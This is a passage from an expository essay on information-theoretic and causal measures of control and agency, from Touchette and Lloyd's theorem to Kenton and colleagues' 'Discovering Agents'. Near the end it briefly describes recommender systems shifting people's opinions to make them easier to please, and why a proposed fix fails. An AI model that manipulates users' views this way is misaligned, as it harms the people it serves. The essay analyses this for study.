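The first two terms on the right are the definition of I(X;C), which completes the proof.

The first step works only if ΔH_open is the maximum over every possible starting distribution. The original paper does not spell this out, but the fuller one does. *Proof Explained*, a guide to the theorem, shows what goes wrong otherwise, using a system that holds a string of five bits. A controller names a string. If it names the right one, the system changes to 00000, and if not, the system changes to one of the other 31 strings at random.

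Suppose the system starts with one of two strings, each with probability ½. A controller that can see the string always names it correctly, so it removes 1 bit of entropy using 1 bit of information. The best blind controller is wrong half the time and leaves 3.48 bits, so it adds 2.48. If we used this figure as the open-loop term, the theorem would limit the sighted controller to −2.48 + 1 = −1.48 bits, even though it removes 1 bit. But if the starting string were certain, a blind controller could name it every time and add no entropy. The correct open-loop term is therefore 0, which gives a limit of 1 bit, exactly what the sighted controller removes.

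### Information that a controller has but doesn't use well

A controller can have full information about a system and still not remove any entropy. A controller in the example could see all five bits and then name the string with every bit reversed, which is never the right string.

Less perverse controllers can waste information too. Suppose the original bit is 0 three quarters of the time, so it has an entropy of 0.81 bits, and the sensor is again wrong 10% of the time. The controller gets 0.41 bits of information about the original bit but removes only 0.34 bits of entropy. The other 0.07 bits are information that the controller's record of its actions holds about the final bit, which is more likely to be wrong if the controller flipped it than if it kept it.

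Touchette and Lloyd give an example of how to avoid such waste. A controller tries to bring an error to zero by measuring it and subtracting the measurement. Both the original error and the sensor's own error follow bell curves. If the curves are equally wide, subtracting the whole measurement replaces the original error with one that has the same spread, so the controller has half a bit of information but removes no entropy. If it subtracts only half the measurement, to allow for the sensor's unreliability, it halves the variance and removes the full half bit.

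The theorem is most useful for inferring how much information a controller had from its results. An observer who knows how the system responds to actions and sees how much entropy disappears can work out the minimum without looking inside the controller. *Proof Explained* illustrates this with a version of the example in which naming the wrong string changes nothing. In this version, a blind controller can remove at most 1 bit of entropy. It removes the full bit if the system is equally likely to start as 00000 or 11111 and the controller names 11111.

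Suppose a controller sees the first four bits of the string and always guesses that the fifth is 1. The table shows what an observer could conclude about it:

| Possible starting strings | Wrong guess | Entropy removed | Open-loop limit | Least information | Actual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 32 | Changes nothing | 2.17 bits | 1 bit | 1.17 bits | 4 bits |
| The 16 that end in 1 | Changes nothing | 4 bits | 1 bit | 3 bits | 4 bits |
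| The 16 that end in 1 | Scrambles the string | 4 bits | 0 bits | 4 bits | 4 bits |

The observer learns more by testing the controller on the right kind of starting states, and more still in an environment where blind actions do badly. This helps anyone who wants to show that a system models its surroundings, but it helps Filan less, because he wanted a verdict before running the program. Such tests can also never show that a controller has *no* information. For example, if clamping the bit is one of the available actions, the open-loop limit is 1 bit, so when a controller observes the bit and flips it when needed, the entropy reduction is no evidence that it observed anything.

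The theorem also covers only one action. The thermostat removed 3 bits with a sensor that gives at most 1 bit per reading, but it takes many readings, and a house also loses heat whatever the controller does. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) reports a similar limit for repeated actions, which applies to a system's physical entropy. It also mentions work on living cells, whose ability to keep the number of molecules steady depends on how many signalling events they can use.

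Repeated observation matters most when a system keeps becoming less predictable. Touchette and Lloyd consider *chaotic* systems, in which small differences between starting states grow rapidly. Suppose every available action doubles the width of the range in which the system might be. Entropy then rises by 1 bit per step even under the best blind controller, so a controller needs at least 1 new bit of information per step to keep the range from growing. It can do this by finding out which half of the range the system is in and steering that half back to the target. A clamp would make observation unnecessary, but a chaotic system may not allow one.

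### Ashby's law

W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines, had found a similar relation in the 1950s. He worked with *variety*, which is the number of different states something can be in, or the logarithm of that number. *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives his law in logarithmic form:

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

D is the set of disturbances, R is the set of responses available to a regulator, and E is the set of outcomes for the variables that matter. K is the variety that passive buffering removes. Ashby summarized the relationship as "only variety can destroy variety". For example, with eight possible disturbances (3 bits), four responses (2 bits) and no buffering, at least two outcomes (1 bit) remain.

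The keep-or-flip controller and the clamp can both reduce a random bit to a single outcome, but they satisfy the law through different terms. The controller has two responses and no buffering, so V(R) is 1 bit and K is 0. The clamp has only one response, so V(R) is 0, but its buffering makes K equal to 1 bit. K plays roughly the same role as Touchette and Lloyd's open-loop term. A regulator that relies on K alone is like a bottle cap, in that it has a single fixed response.

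However, V(R) counts the regulator's possible responses and ignores whether it uses them at the right time. A controller that tosses a coin to decide whether to flip a random bit has as many responses as one that looks at the bit first. Ashby's law therefore allows both to remove the full bit of entropy, though the coin-tossing controller removes none. Mutual information gives a stricter limit, because it can't exceed the entropy of the controller's actions, which can't exceed the logarithm of their number.

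Ashby (1958), in *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems*, connected his law to Shannon's theorem on how much noise an engineer can remove from a message by sending corrections over a second channel. In this analogy, a disturbance is noise and a regulator's response is a correction. To correct errors, the engineer must know where they are and have a channel with enough capacity to send that information.

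### How much one bit can unlock

Wentworth asked how many bits of optimization one bit of observation can allow, a question the theorem seems to have already answered. He conjectured that observing n bits would allow at most n extra bits of optimization.

Unlike entropy reduction, his measure is how much someone could learn about a system's randomly assigned goal by looking at the outcome. Suppose the goal is to make a random bit 0 or 1. A controller that keeps or flips the bit without seeing it scores 0 bits, because the outcome is random whatever the goal. A controller that sees the bit scores 1 bit, because it can produce whichever value the goal requires. A clamp that always outputs 0 removes one bit of entropy but scores 0 bits, because its outcome is the same whatever the goal.

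The conjecture holds in this example, but Wentworth himself found a counterexample, with help from commenters. The system sends a million-bit message together with a guess at a random 50-bit password. If the guess is right, the outcome is the message, and otherwise it is 0. A system that has seen the password can send whichever message suits its goal, so it scores a million bits. A system that has to guess almost never guesses correctly, so it scores about a billionth of a bit. Observing 50 bits adds about a million bits of optimization, or 20,000 for each bit observed.

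Observing a single bit can increase the score by any amount. With a one-bit password, a guess is right half the time, so seeing the password roughly doubles the score, from about half a million bits to a million. A longer message would make the difference larger. Wentworth suggested that observing one bit might, at most, roughly double the score. He noted that this can't be the whole rule, because in the keep-or-flip example one bit takes the score from 0 to 1. A commenter saw no reason to expect any fixed limit.

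This doesn't contradict Touchette and Lloyd's theorem. Imagine a disk that holds a million random bits and goes blank when someone enters the right 50-bit password. Someone who has seen the password can remove a million bits of entropy. A blind controller could do the same if the password were certain from the start. The theorem's open-loop term covers every starting distribution, so it already includes the million bits.

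Touchette and Lloyd describe their result as showing that each bit of information lets a controller remove at most one more bit of entropy than it could without that information. This is true only if the comparison is with a blind controller in its most favourable circumstances. Compared with a blind controller that faces the same unknown password, a controller that observes one bit can remove far more than one extra bit of entropy.

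One commenter thought the password was something of a cheat, because the world as a whole doesn't work like a lock. If it did, people could get enormous results from a small formula or gesture, as in stories about magic. Someone replied that a little knowledge often does have large effects. For example, knowing which catalyst to use to make ammonia let people produce huge amounts of fertilizer and explosives.

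The commenter replied that the catalyst is a fact about how the world works, while the conjecture was about the world's current state. A chemist still has to know what is in each tank, and more tanks means more to know. The same distinction applies to the theorem. I(X;C) measures how much information a controller has about the system's state, while the effects of its actions are fixed in advance, so anything the controller has learned about those effects doesn't count. *Proof Explained* lists a result about modelling the effects of actions as a possible extension.

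### What entropy leaves out

Low entropy means that an outcome is predictable, but not that anyone wanted it. Suppose a controller is meant to set a bit to 0, but its sensor is always wrong. The controller flips every 0 and keeps every 1, so the bit always ends up as 1. It has 1 bit of information, removes 1 bit of entropy and fails every time. It scores the same as a controller with a perfect sensor on every measure in the table above.

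Some goals require high entropy. A dealer who shuffles a new pack of cards well takes it from one known order to about 2²²⁶ equally likely ones. The second inequality scores this at −226 bits, even though the shuffle achieves the dealer's goal. The spaceship's crew likewise prefer a slightly unpredictable temperature around 21 degrees to perfectly predictable cold.

*Proof Explained* lists a natural extension of the theorem, replacing entropy with expected utility, as an open problem. Simply substituting utility for entropy doesn't work. Each combination of starting state and action gives some average gain in utility, and a blind controller can get the largest of these gains if the system happens to start in the right state. No controller can do better, because its average gain is an average over such combinations. The limit therefore holds without the information term, however much a controller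 observes.

A bound can still take account of a target if we compare the controller with one that performs the same actions equally often but at random times. Suppose a traveller wants to go out with an umbrella when it rains and without one when it is dry, and always succeeds. Someone who took an umbrella on half of all days without checking the weather would be right half the time in either weather, so being right every time requires at least −log₂ ½ = 1 bit of information about the weather. Touchette and Lloyd's theorem does not give this bound if the traveller can also stay in bed. Staying in bed makes the outcome perfectly predictable, because the traveller never goes out suitably equipped, so the open-loop limit on entropy reduction is already 1 bit.

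An optimizer may observe first and act later without observing. Someone who memorizes a password today and types it with their eyes closed tomorrow is still using information about the lock. The theorem accounts for this because mutual information depends on what can be inferred about the system from the controller's state, not on whether a sensor is on. Touchette and Lloyd similarly note that even an open-loop controller, if it acts continuously, has some information about the system because its past actions have affected that system. They therefore count only the information that the latest observation adds.

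A harder case is a traveller who has kept a weather diary for years, found that it rains on nine days out of ten, and now takes an umbrella every morning without checking the weather. We can't learn anything about today's weather from the umbrella, so I(X;C) is 0, as it would be if someone had glued the umbrella to the traveller's bag. But if the traveller had lived in a desert, they would have left it at home. Among many such travellers, half in rainy towns and half in deserts, we could tell from the umbrella which kind of place each lived in, and the mutual information would be 1 bit. I(X;C) reflects the traveller's observations only when X includes the climate as well as the day's weather.

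## Measuring influence from world to system and from system to world

Suppose a security camera films a room that can be in any of 1,024 equally likely arrangements, each of which gives a different picture. The picture then shares 10 bits of information with the room. A simple thermostat gets at most 1 bit from each reading, but it acts on that bit, while the camera doesn't act on the picture. Mutual information doesn't measure this difference. It also has no direction, since the room provides as much information about the picture as the picture does about the room.

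### Information that a system needs

*Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics* (Kolchinsky and Wolpert, 2018) distinguishes two kinds of information. *Syntactic information* is any correlation between a system and its surroundings. *Semantic information* is the part that affects whether the system goes on existing.

To measure it, they first choose a *viability function*, which gives a number for how far the system still exists at a later time τ. They use negative entropy:

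V = −H(X at time τ)

The atoms of a bacterium could be arranged in a vast number of ways, but only a tiny fraction of these make a living bacterium. So if the system's state becomes very uncertain, the system is unlikely to be in one of the few states in which it can maintain itself.

The second step is to scramble the correlation between the system and its environment at the start:

p(x, y) → p(x) × p(y)

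Scrambling leaves the probability of each system state and each environment state unchanged, but removes all the information the system and environment carry about each other. The *value* of that information is the system's actual viability at time τ minus its viability at τ after scrambling.

For example, some birds hide food and remember where it is. If we moved such birds to random forests, many more of them would die within a year, so their information has a high value. Moving rocks between fields would make almost no difference to how many crumble in a year. A hurricane, unlike a rock, needs a constant supply of energy, but it would be in much the same condition after an hour over a different patch of warm ocean. The camera is like the rock, because it would last just as long if someone swapped its pictures for another camera's.

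Full scrambling shows whether the information matters, but not which parts of it matter. The third step is to scramble only some of it, by treating some states of the environment as if the system couldn't tell them apart. Kolchinsky and Wolpert look for the scrambling that removes the most information without changing viability. The amount of semantic information is the number of bits that remain. If a system has 1 bit of information about which of two places contains food, and 1,000 bits about things that don't affect it, this procedure removes the 1,000 bits and leaves 1 bit of semantic information.

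Their worked example is a simulated agent in the middle of a row of five locations. Food is equally likely to be at any of the five, and the agent starts with exact information about the food's location, which amounts to log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. The agent moves toward the location in its memory and eats if it comes within one location of the food. If it goes too long without eating, it enters a high-entropy state that represents death and is almost impossible to leave.

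When the food is at location 2, 3 or 4, the agent can eat without moving, so it doesn't need to distinguish these locations. It only needs to know whether the food is at the left end, at the right end or nearby. These have probabilities of 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5, so the amount of semantic information is:

2 × 1/5 × log₂ 5 + 3/5 × log₂ (5/3) ≈ 1.37 bits

This is about 60% of the information the agent has. If we scramble all of it, the agent heads for a random location. It then misses the food three times in five when the food is at either end, so it misses 24% of the time overall. Because death is such a disordered state, scrambling lowers viability by 22.1 bits, or about 9.5 bits for each bit of information lost. Kolchinsky and Wolpert treat this ratio as the benefit of the information relative to the least energy needed to acquire it, since the energy for one bit could instead have removed one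 bit of entropy from the system.

In a variation, the agent moves away from the food, and the value of its information is negative. The *amount* of semantic information can't be negative, because it counts every bit that affects viability, whether for better or worse. So we need the value as well as the amount to know whether a system uses its information to its own benefit.

The bird and the simulated agent have their information from the start. For information that arrives later, such as a bacterium's readings of the chemicals around it, Kolchinsky and Wolpert scramble the *transfer entropy* at each step:

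I(Yₜ ; Xₜ₊₁ | Xₜ)

Transfer entropy from the environment to the system measures how much the environment's present state reveals about the system's next state, beyond what the system's own present state reveals. A camera has high transfer entropy while it is filming, but scrambling the information it receives wouldn't make it fail sooner.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest using these measures to define agency, so that a system with higher scores counts as more of an autonomous agent. They also suggest finding agents automatically by searching for the ways of dividing the world into a system and an environment that give the highest scores. This would help with Demski's objection that someone has to identify an agent before measuring its optimization. However, they leave the search to future work, and any realistic world can be divided in an enormous number of ways.

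The measure gives sensible results for the bottle cap, which lasts just as long without information about its surroundings, and for the liver, which would die along with its owner if it stopped responding to the blood. But it fails for a chess program. If we took many chess programs halfway through their games and swapped the board positions stored in their memories, they would play terribly but still exist afterwards, so none of their information about the board would count as semantic.

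The problem is choosing survival as the outcome that matters. Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that the scientist chooses the viability function, but argue that this is less arbitrary than assigning a goal, because viability applies to any physical system and a system almost always has to survive to achieve anything else. The second point is a good reason to expect many optimizers to protect themselves, but it doesn't make survival their goal. For example, a chess program can win a game even if it has no need to survive beyond it.

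### Empowerment and plasticity

Other researchers measure influence without reference to survival. *Empowerment*, which Klyubin and colleagues introduced in 2005, is the most information that a system's actions can carry into its later observations:

empowerment = max I(A₁, …, Aₙ ; Oₙ)

Here A₁ to Aₙ are the actions, Oₙ is the observation that follows them, and the maximum is over all ways of choosing the actions without using observations. Someone who can see a lamp and reach its switch has 1 bit of empowerment. If the lamp does the opposite of the switch's setting 10% of the time, they have 0.53 bits, and if they can't see the lamp, they have none. A person who never touches the switch has as much empowerment as one who uses it constantly, because empowerment depends on what they could do.

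*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) defines a counterpart to empowerment called *plasticity*, which measures how much a system's observations shape its actions. Ordinary mutual information isn't suitable when influence can run both ways, because it doesn't show the direction of influence. For example, suppose two rooms each contain a robot arm and a lamp. In the first room, the lamp flickers at random and the arm copies it a moment later, going up when the lamp is on and down when it is off. In the second, the arm moves at random and the lamp copies it. In both rooms, the mutual information between the records of the arm and the lamp is about 1 bit per flicker.

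*Directed information* uses the order of events to separate the two cases. In the direction from observations to actions, it is:

I(O → A) = Σ I(observations before step i ; Aᵢ | actions before step i)

Each term measures how much the earlier observations reveal about the next action, beyond what the earlier actions reveal. The formula for the other direction swaps actions and observations, and the two quantities add up to the ordinary mutual information. All the information runs from lamp to arm in the first room and from arm to lamp in the second.

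The order of events alone wouldn't prove causation if a third factor affected both records, as illness affects both a liver and a bank balance. The model used by Abel and colleagues excludes such a factor, because each action depends only on earlier actions, earlier observations, and the agent's own randomness.

Plasticity is the largest directed information from a system's observations to its actions across a chosen set of environments. It is zero for a system that always does the same thing, follows a fixed schedule or responds only to its own past actions. A deterministic system can still have positive plasticity, for example if it copies a randomly flickering lamp.

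The "mirror" in the title refers to a symmetry in the model. An agent is a rule that turns a history into an action, and an environment is a rule that turns a history into an observation, so we can swap the two labels. An agent's plasticity therefore equals its environment's empowerment, and vice versa. If Alice and Bob play poker, the influence of Bob's bets on Alice's is both his empowerment and her plasticity.

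Abel and colleagues speculate that a system is an agent if and only if it has some empowerment and some plasticity. This excludes the bottle cap, which does the same thing whatever happens, and a fixed camera whose pictures have no effect on what it films later. But because the two properties are symmetric, if a thermostat and a house influence each other, the house also has both, with the thermostat as its environment. The test would therefore make the house an agent whenever the thermostat is one. Treating both sides alike is right for two poker players but wrong for a thermostat and a house. Semantic information avoids this problem because it depends on the viability of only one side. A bacterium needs information about the fluid it swims in, but the fluid needs none about the bacterium.

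### The trade-off between them

Abel and colleagues also prove that a particular agent can't have the greatest possible empowerment and plasticity at the same time. Over the same n steps in the same environment:

empowerment + plasticity ≤ n × log₂ k

where k is the number of possible actions or the number of possible observations, whichever is smaller. The proof is short. The two quantities are the two directions of information between the record of actions and the record of observations, so their sum is the mutual information, which can't exceed the entropy of either record. The arm and the lamp have two states each, so they share at most 1 bit per step. If the arm spends every step copying the lamp, its movements can't also bring anything new to the lamp.

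They illustrate the trade-off with a mouse in a corridor of rooms, each with a light and a lever. In the room at the left end, the lever does nothing and a coin flip decides whether the light is on. In the room at the right end, the mouse has full control of the light. Suppose the lever has an "on" and an "off" position, and that in the middle room the light obeys the lever half the time and the coin the other half. The light then matches the lever three quarters of the time, so the mouse's choice can contribute 0.19 bits to the state of the light, and the mouse learns the other 0.81 bits by seeing it. The trade-off applies only within a single stretch of time, so the mouse could first learn on the left and then go to the right to use what it has learned.

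Both quantities behave strangely when nothing is random. If a spaceship always cools in exactly the same way, a record of when its heater has been on is enough to predict when the thermostat will next switch it. Knowing the temperature adds nothing, so the thermostat's plasticity is zero. Abel and colleagues say that nothing could have happened differently in such an environment, so the agent had nothing to respond to. They suggest considering a set of environments that an experimenter could create by intervening. But plasticity is the largest value in any single environment, and every fully predictable environment gives zero, so the experimenter would also have to pick among the environments at random. Similarly, the umbrella carried no information about the climate until we considered travellers from both rainy towns and deserts.

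By the same symmetry, a thermostat that follows a fixed rule has no empowerment if we consider only what it actually does, even though its heater warms the house. Someone who has the full record of temperatures can work out when the heater was on, so the heater's record doesn't help them predict the next temperature. The original definition avoids this result because its maximum includes ways of using the heater that the thermostat never tries.

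### Choice, effect and asymmetry

Hafez, Nazeri and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence*, define agency as the capacity to act on predictions. They test for it with three conditions on a state S, an action A and the next state S′:

H(A | S) > 0

I(A ; S′ | S) > 0

H(S′ | S, A) ≠ H(S, A | S′)

The first condition, *choice*, is that the state doesn't fully determine the action. The second, *effect*, is that knowing the action helps predict the next state, even when the present state is already known. The third, *asymmetry*, is that predicting the next state from the present state and action leaves a different amount of uncertainty than inferring the present state and action from the next state.

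We can try these conditions on a room that is either cold or warm each hour. It will be warm next hour if the heater is on now, and cold if the heater is off. A thermostat turns the heater on when the room is cold and off when it is warm, so the room alternates. A second thermostat follows the same rule but makes a mistake 10% of the time. A third device ignores the room and flips a coin. If we look at a random hour, the room is equally likely to be cold or warm in each case, and the results are:

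| Device | Choice | Effect | Asymmetry (forward minus backward) | Shared fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0.33 |
| Thermostat that is wrong 10% of the time | 0.47 bits | 0.47 bits | −0.47 bits | 0.33 |
| Coin flips | 1 bit | 1 bit | −1 bit | 0.33 |

The coin-flip heater meets all three conditions, while the reliable thermostat meets none. Adding a fault makes the thermostat count as an agent, and its score rises as the fault gets worse, until the thermostat is no better than a coin. Any definition on which agents select actions for their effects should score the reliable thermostat higher than the faulty one.

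The thermostat fails the choice condition because it is predictable, so it must also fail the effect condition. The information an action adds about the next state, beyond what the present state provides, can't exceed the action's own uncertainty. But if someone held the heater off in a cold room, the room would stay cold. The formula misses this effect because it only measures what normally happens, not what would happen under an intervention.

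The asymmetry condition adds little. Its two sides differ by:

H(S′) − H(S) − H(A | S)

When the overall distribution of states is steady, the first two terms cancel, and the asymmetry is the negative of the amount of choice. Otherwise, there can be asymmetry without any action. For example, if a ball starts at one of eight equally likely heights in a valley and always rolls to the bottom, the entropy falls from 3 bits to 0, so the asymmetry is −3 bits.

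The formula gives zero asymmetry for any steady process without an action, even a completely random one. Hafez and colleagues found almost no asymmetry in a double pendulum, a passive system that can move chaotically, and an asymmetry of −0.56 in a simulated running robot. They interpret this as a difference between physics and agency, but the pendulum's result could follow from its lack of an action.

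They also report the fraction of the total entropy that the state and action share with the next state:

I(S, A ; S′) ÷ [H(S) + H(A) + H(S′)]

This was 0.48 for the pendulum and 0.33 for the robot, and they interpret the lower figure as a downside of being able to act. All three heaters also score 0.33. If we leave the action out of the formula for the reliable thermostat, its score rises to 0.5, even though the action adds no information beyond the state. So at least some of the drop can come from adding a third variable to the denominator.

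The amount of choice also depends on how finely we record the state. Hafez and colleagues sort continuous measurements into bins. If the bins are half a degree wide and a thermostat switches at 20.3 degrees, the heater is sometimes on and sometimes off in the bin from 20 to 20.5, so the thermostat appears to have a choice. For language models, they cite the random sampling of each word as evidence of choice. The same model would fail the condition if its operator set it to always produce the most probable word.

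The measures may be more useful for detecting when something has gone wrong. Hafez and colleagues disturbed trained robots in 168 trials, for example by changing gravity or adding noise to their sensors. A monitor that combined the shared fraction, the asymmetry and the two uncertainties behind it detected 89% of the disturbances, compared with 44% for a monitor based on the robots' reward. It was also more than four times as fast. This is good evidence that the measures track how the robot and its surroundings affect each other, though they could do so without being a good test of agency.

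*From Prediction to Self* (Ye, 2026) proposes a measure with a similar weakness. *Agency gain* is the error of a predictor that doesn't have a system's action as input minus the error of one that does. Suppose the action is equally likely to be +1 or −1 and adds twice its value to what the system observes next. Without the action as input, the best prediction is the midpoint, which is off by 2. This adds 4 to the squared error, so the random action gets a large agency gain. If the action instead follows a fixed rule from the system's internal state, which both predictors have as input, an ideal predictor can compute the action from that state and the gain is zero.

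Ye's experiments show that it matters whether a system's own state drives its actions. Ye trained two small neural networks to represent whether they were currently acting. The first network's state determined its action, while statistically matched noise determined the second's. Both reached over 90% accuracy. After Ye stopped training them and ran them for another 5,000 steps, the first was still 94.9% accurate, while the second had fallen to 53.9%, close to chance. Ye concludes that such a representation lasts only when it helps the network predict what it will observe. The two networks differ in the same way as a thermostat and a coin-flip heater, but agency gain doesn't measure that difference.

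### Systems that change their own rules

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, look at how a system processes information instead of how much it exchanges. They argue that behaviour alone is a poor guide, since the best poker player may lose with bad cards and still have the capacity to win with better ones. They divide systems into three classes:

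| Class | How it turns inputs into outputs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I | Reacts directly, with no memory | A simple reflex |
| II | Has internal states, but follows a fixed rule | An electronic filter that smooths a signal |
| III | Has a rule that changes as a result of its own past activity | A system that adapts to its inputs |

They propose that only systems in Class III can be agents, but they don't claim that all of them are. A river carves its bed, and the bed changes how the river carries later rain, so the river seems to belong to Class III without being an agent. This isn't a counterexample, because membership in Class III is only meant to be necessary for agency.

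The coin-flip heater fails because it doesn't adapt, which is an improvement on the previous test. The thermostat fails too, though its class is unclear. Kagan and colleagues list on/off thermostats in Class I and "Bang Bang" thermostats in Class II, but these are two names for the same kind of device. The confusion arises because their two criteria don't always agree. An on/off thermostat may have no memory, which suggests Class I. But they also require that we can recover a Class I system's input from its output, apart from noise, and we can't recover the temperature from whether the heater is on.

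The boundary between Class II and Class III is harder to defend because it depends on where we choose to separate a system's internal state from its rule. A computer program that learns is a fixed set of instructions acting on a changing memory. It belongs in Class II if we count the learned numbers as part of its state, since its rule then never changes, and in Class III if we count them as part of its rule.

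The condition is probably also unnecessary for agency in the sense of selecting actions for their effects. A chess program can compare the consequences of its moves without ever changing its search procedure or scoring rule. Learning from its games might make it a better player, but it already chooses moves for their consequences.

### Which outcome the influence serves

Empowerment, plasticity and the three conditions all detect *coupling*, meaning that one thing's state affects another's, but they don't identify which outcome the coupling serves. If we swapped "warm" and "cold" throughout a room's records, every entropy and mutual information would stay the same. So we can't use a formula built only from these quantities to determine whether a heater is there to keep the room warm or cold.

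Kapelko (2026), in *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments*, claims that empowerment ensures movement toward a goal. Kapelko writes empowerment as the variety of possible outcomes minus their uncertainty once the action is known, so an agent that maximizes it does have a goal, which is to keep many options with reliable results. But a system can have empowerment without seeking it. Two people with identical lamps each have 1 bit of empowerment, even if one always wants the light on and the other always wants it off.

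Semantic information is different because its definition starts with an ordering of outcomes. We could replace survival with any other ordering and follow the same steps. If viability is the chance that a chess program wins, scrambling the program's information about the board lowers viability, so that information counts as semantic. If viability is the chance that a house is between 20 and 22 degrees, the thermostat's reading counts as semantic, while the coin-flip heater has no information to scramble.

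This version also handles the camera correctly, but it brings back Filan's problem with the liver. The liver's information about the blood has value for its owner's bank balance as well as for health. Scrambling shows that the liver's response to the blood matters for both outcomes, but it does not show whether the liver would respond differently if health no longer brought in money.

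## Systems that would act differently if their actions had different effects

Whether a liver works for the sake of its owner's income depends on what the liver would do if health stopped bringing in money. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this kind of question to define an agent as, roughly, a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world.

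The simplest example is a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. An engineer who wanted to stop the water couldn't have chosen a better one. But if the pipe had been wider, the rock would have been the same size and the water would have flowed past it. By contrast, a firm that sets its price to maximize profit would charge a different amount if its customers cared more about price and the firm knew this.

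The idea is older in philosophy. On the account that Koons (1998) attributes to Charles Taylor and Larry Wright, behaviour B occurs for the sake of a goal G when two conditions hold:

1. B tends to bring about G.
2. B occurs because it tends to bring about G.

The rock meets the first condition but not the second. The second can look like backward causation, because the goal comes after the behaviour it is supposed to explain. In *Wright on Teleological Descriptions of Goal-Directed Behavior* (online 2022), Nissen argues that Wright doesn't avoid this problem for nonhuman behaviour. Nissen also objects that Wright's account can't cover some behaviour directed at impossible goals, because nothing tends to bring such goals about.

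The causal definition largely avoids both problems. The firm's price is influenced by how prices affect profit, which the firm can learn before it acts, rather than by its future profit. The definition also doesn't require success. The woman who presses a button to create paintings, not knowing that it destroys them, fails Wright's first condition, but Kenton and colleagues still count her as an agent because she would stop if she learned what the button did.

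### Mechanisms that respond to other mechanisms

Kenton and colleagues call rain, umbrella and soaking *object-level variables*. They pair each one with a *mechanism variable*, which specifies how the object-level variable depends on its causes. The mechanism for the umbrella is the traveller's policy. Cutting holes in the umbrella changes the mechanism for soaking, and if the traveller then stops carrying it, the policy has responded to that mechanism.

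People who study causation often assume that mechanisms don't respond to each other. For example, the physical law that relates altitude to temperature is the same in a flat country and a mountainous one. Kenton and colleagues allow mechanisms to respond to each other, represent these responses as arrows, and use the arrows to identify agents.

They illustrate this with a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares, which chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and slips to the other side with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. A mouse that chooses right can get the cheese by going where it meant to or by slipping:

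0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

Choosing left succeeds only 30% of the time. Changing the ice or the cheese can reverse this:

| Chance of ending up on the chosen side | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Success if the mouse chooses right | Success if it chooses left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 70% | 30% |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 30% | 70% |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 30% | 70% |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 70% | 30% |

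A mouse that wants cheese and knows the odds goes right in the first and last cases and left in the second and third. A clockwork mouse that always goes right does just as well in the first case, but usually misses the cheese in the second and third.

The mouse must be able to find out about the change. Kenton and colleagues imagine putting it on the ice many times, so that it can learn from earlier trials. If an experimenter moves the cheese in one trial, after the mouse has settled on a policy, the experimenter is intervening on an object-level variable, and the mouse has no chance to respond. To intervene on a mechanism, the experimenter changes the odds in every trial, waits until the mouse has finished learning, and then looks at its policy.

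### Telling ends from means

Kenton and colleagues give an algorithm for finding the arrows. To test whether one variable affects another, an experimenter holds all the other variables fixed, changes the first and checks whether the second responds. In the mouse example, which has six variables counting the mechanisms, the experimenter would find that the mouse's choice affects its position and its position affects whether it gets the cheese. The mouse's policy would also respond to the ice and to how likely the cheese is to be in each place.

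This doesn't yet show whether the mouse cares where it stands only because of the cheese or also likes one side for its own sake. The algorithm distinguishes these possibilities by cutting off the effects of a variable and letting the mouse learn about the cut.

Suppose the experimenter starts delivering the cheese by coin toss, wherever the mouse ends up. A mouse that only wants cheese then has no reason to respond to the ice, but one that likes being on the right will still take the ice into account. The algorithm therefore treats position as a means if the response to the ice disappears. Getting the cheese has no further effects in this model, so there are no effects to cut, and the mouse still responds to the cheese odds.

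The experimenter also needs to check that the mouse responds because of what its choice achieves. Suppose the mouse ends up on the same square whatever it chooses. A mouse that chooses in order to get cheese then has no reason to change its choice when the cheese odds change, but a mouse that automatically turns toward the usual smell of cheese will still turn toward it. That automatic response doesn't count as a decision.

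Kenton and colleagues call an arrow between mechanisms *terminal* if it survives the first kind of cut and disappears under the second. Their second algorithm uses the terminal arrows to label the variables. If a terminal arrow runs from the mechanism of one variable to the mechanism of another, the first variable is a *utility*, something an agent values for itself, and the second is a *decision*. Decisions and utilities linked by terminal arrows belong to the same agent. The mouse's choice is therefore a decision, getting the cheese is its utility, and its position is neither. (A third algorithm works backwards from the labels to the arrows.)

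The procedure can give surprising results for systems with several parts. In an *actor-critic* system, a common design in reinforcement learning, a critic estimates the reward for each possible action and an actor chooses the action with the highest estimate. If actions start to have different effects on the world, the critic changes its estimates. The actor changes its policy only if the estimates change. The procedure therefore finds two agents, the actor, which pursues high estimates, and the critic, which pursues accurate ones. Neither pursues the reward, though the system as a whole seems to. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a coarser model, with one agent that pursues the reward, is also accurate.

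They also reconsider a proposal that one of them, Everitt, had made earlier with others for stopping recommender systems from shifting people's opinions to make them easier to please. The proposal was to reward the system for the clicks predicted by a model of a user's original opinions, instead of for actual clicks. But if engineers trained that model on past clicks, a change in how recommendations affect people's opinions would change the predictions, and so change what the system recommends. The system's policy would then depend on its influence over people, which is what the proposal was meant to prevent.

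### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem concerns systems that really do consist of agents with decisions and utilities, along with other variables. If five assumptions hold, the two algorithms find every decision and utility, label nothing else as one, and correctly determine which belong to the same agent:

| Assumption | Why the proof needs it |
|---|---|
| Each agent's decisions and utilities form a connected group, separate from those of other agents | Otherwise the algorithms can merge agents or miss them |
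| Every agent chooses the best policy in every situation, whatever the experimenter changes | Agents must respond when the best policy changes |
| An agent with several equally good policies picks among them in a fixed order | Agents must not switch policies for no reason |
| Only the mechanisms of decisions have terminal arrows pointing to them | Nothing else may look like a decision |
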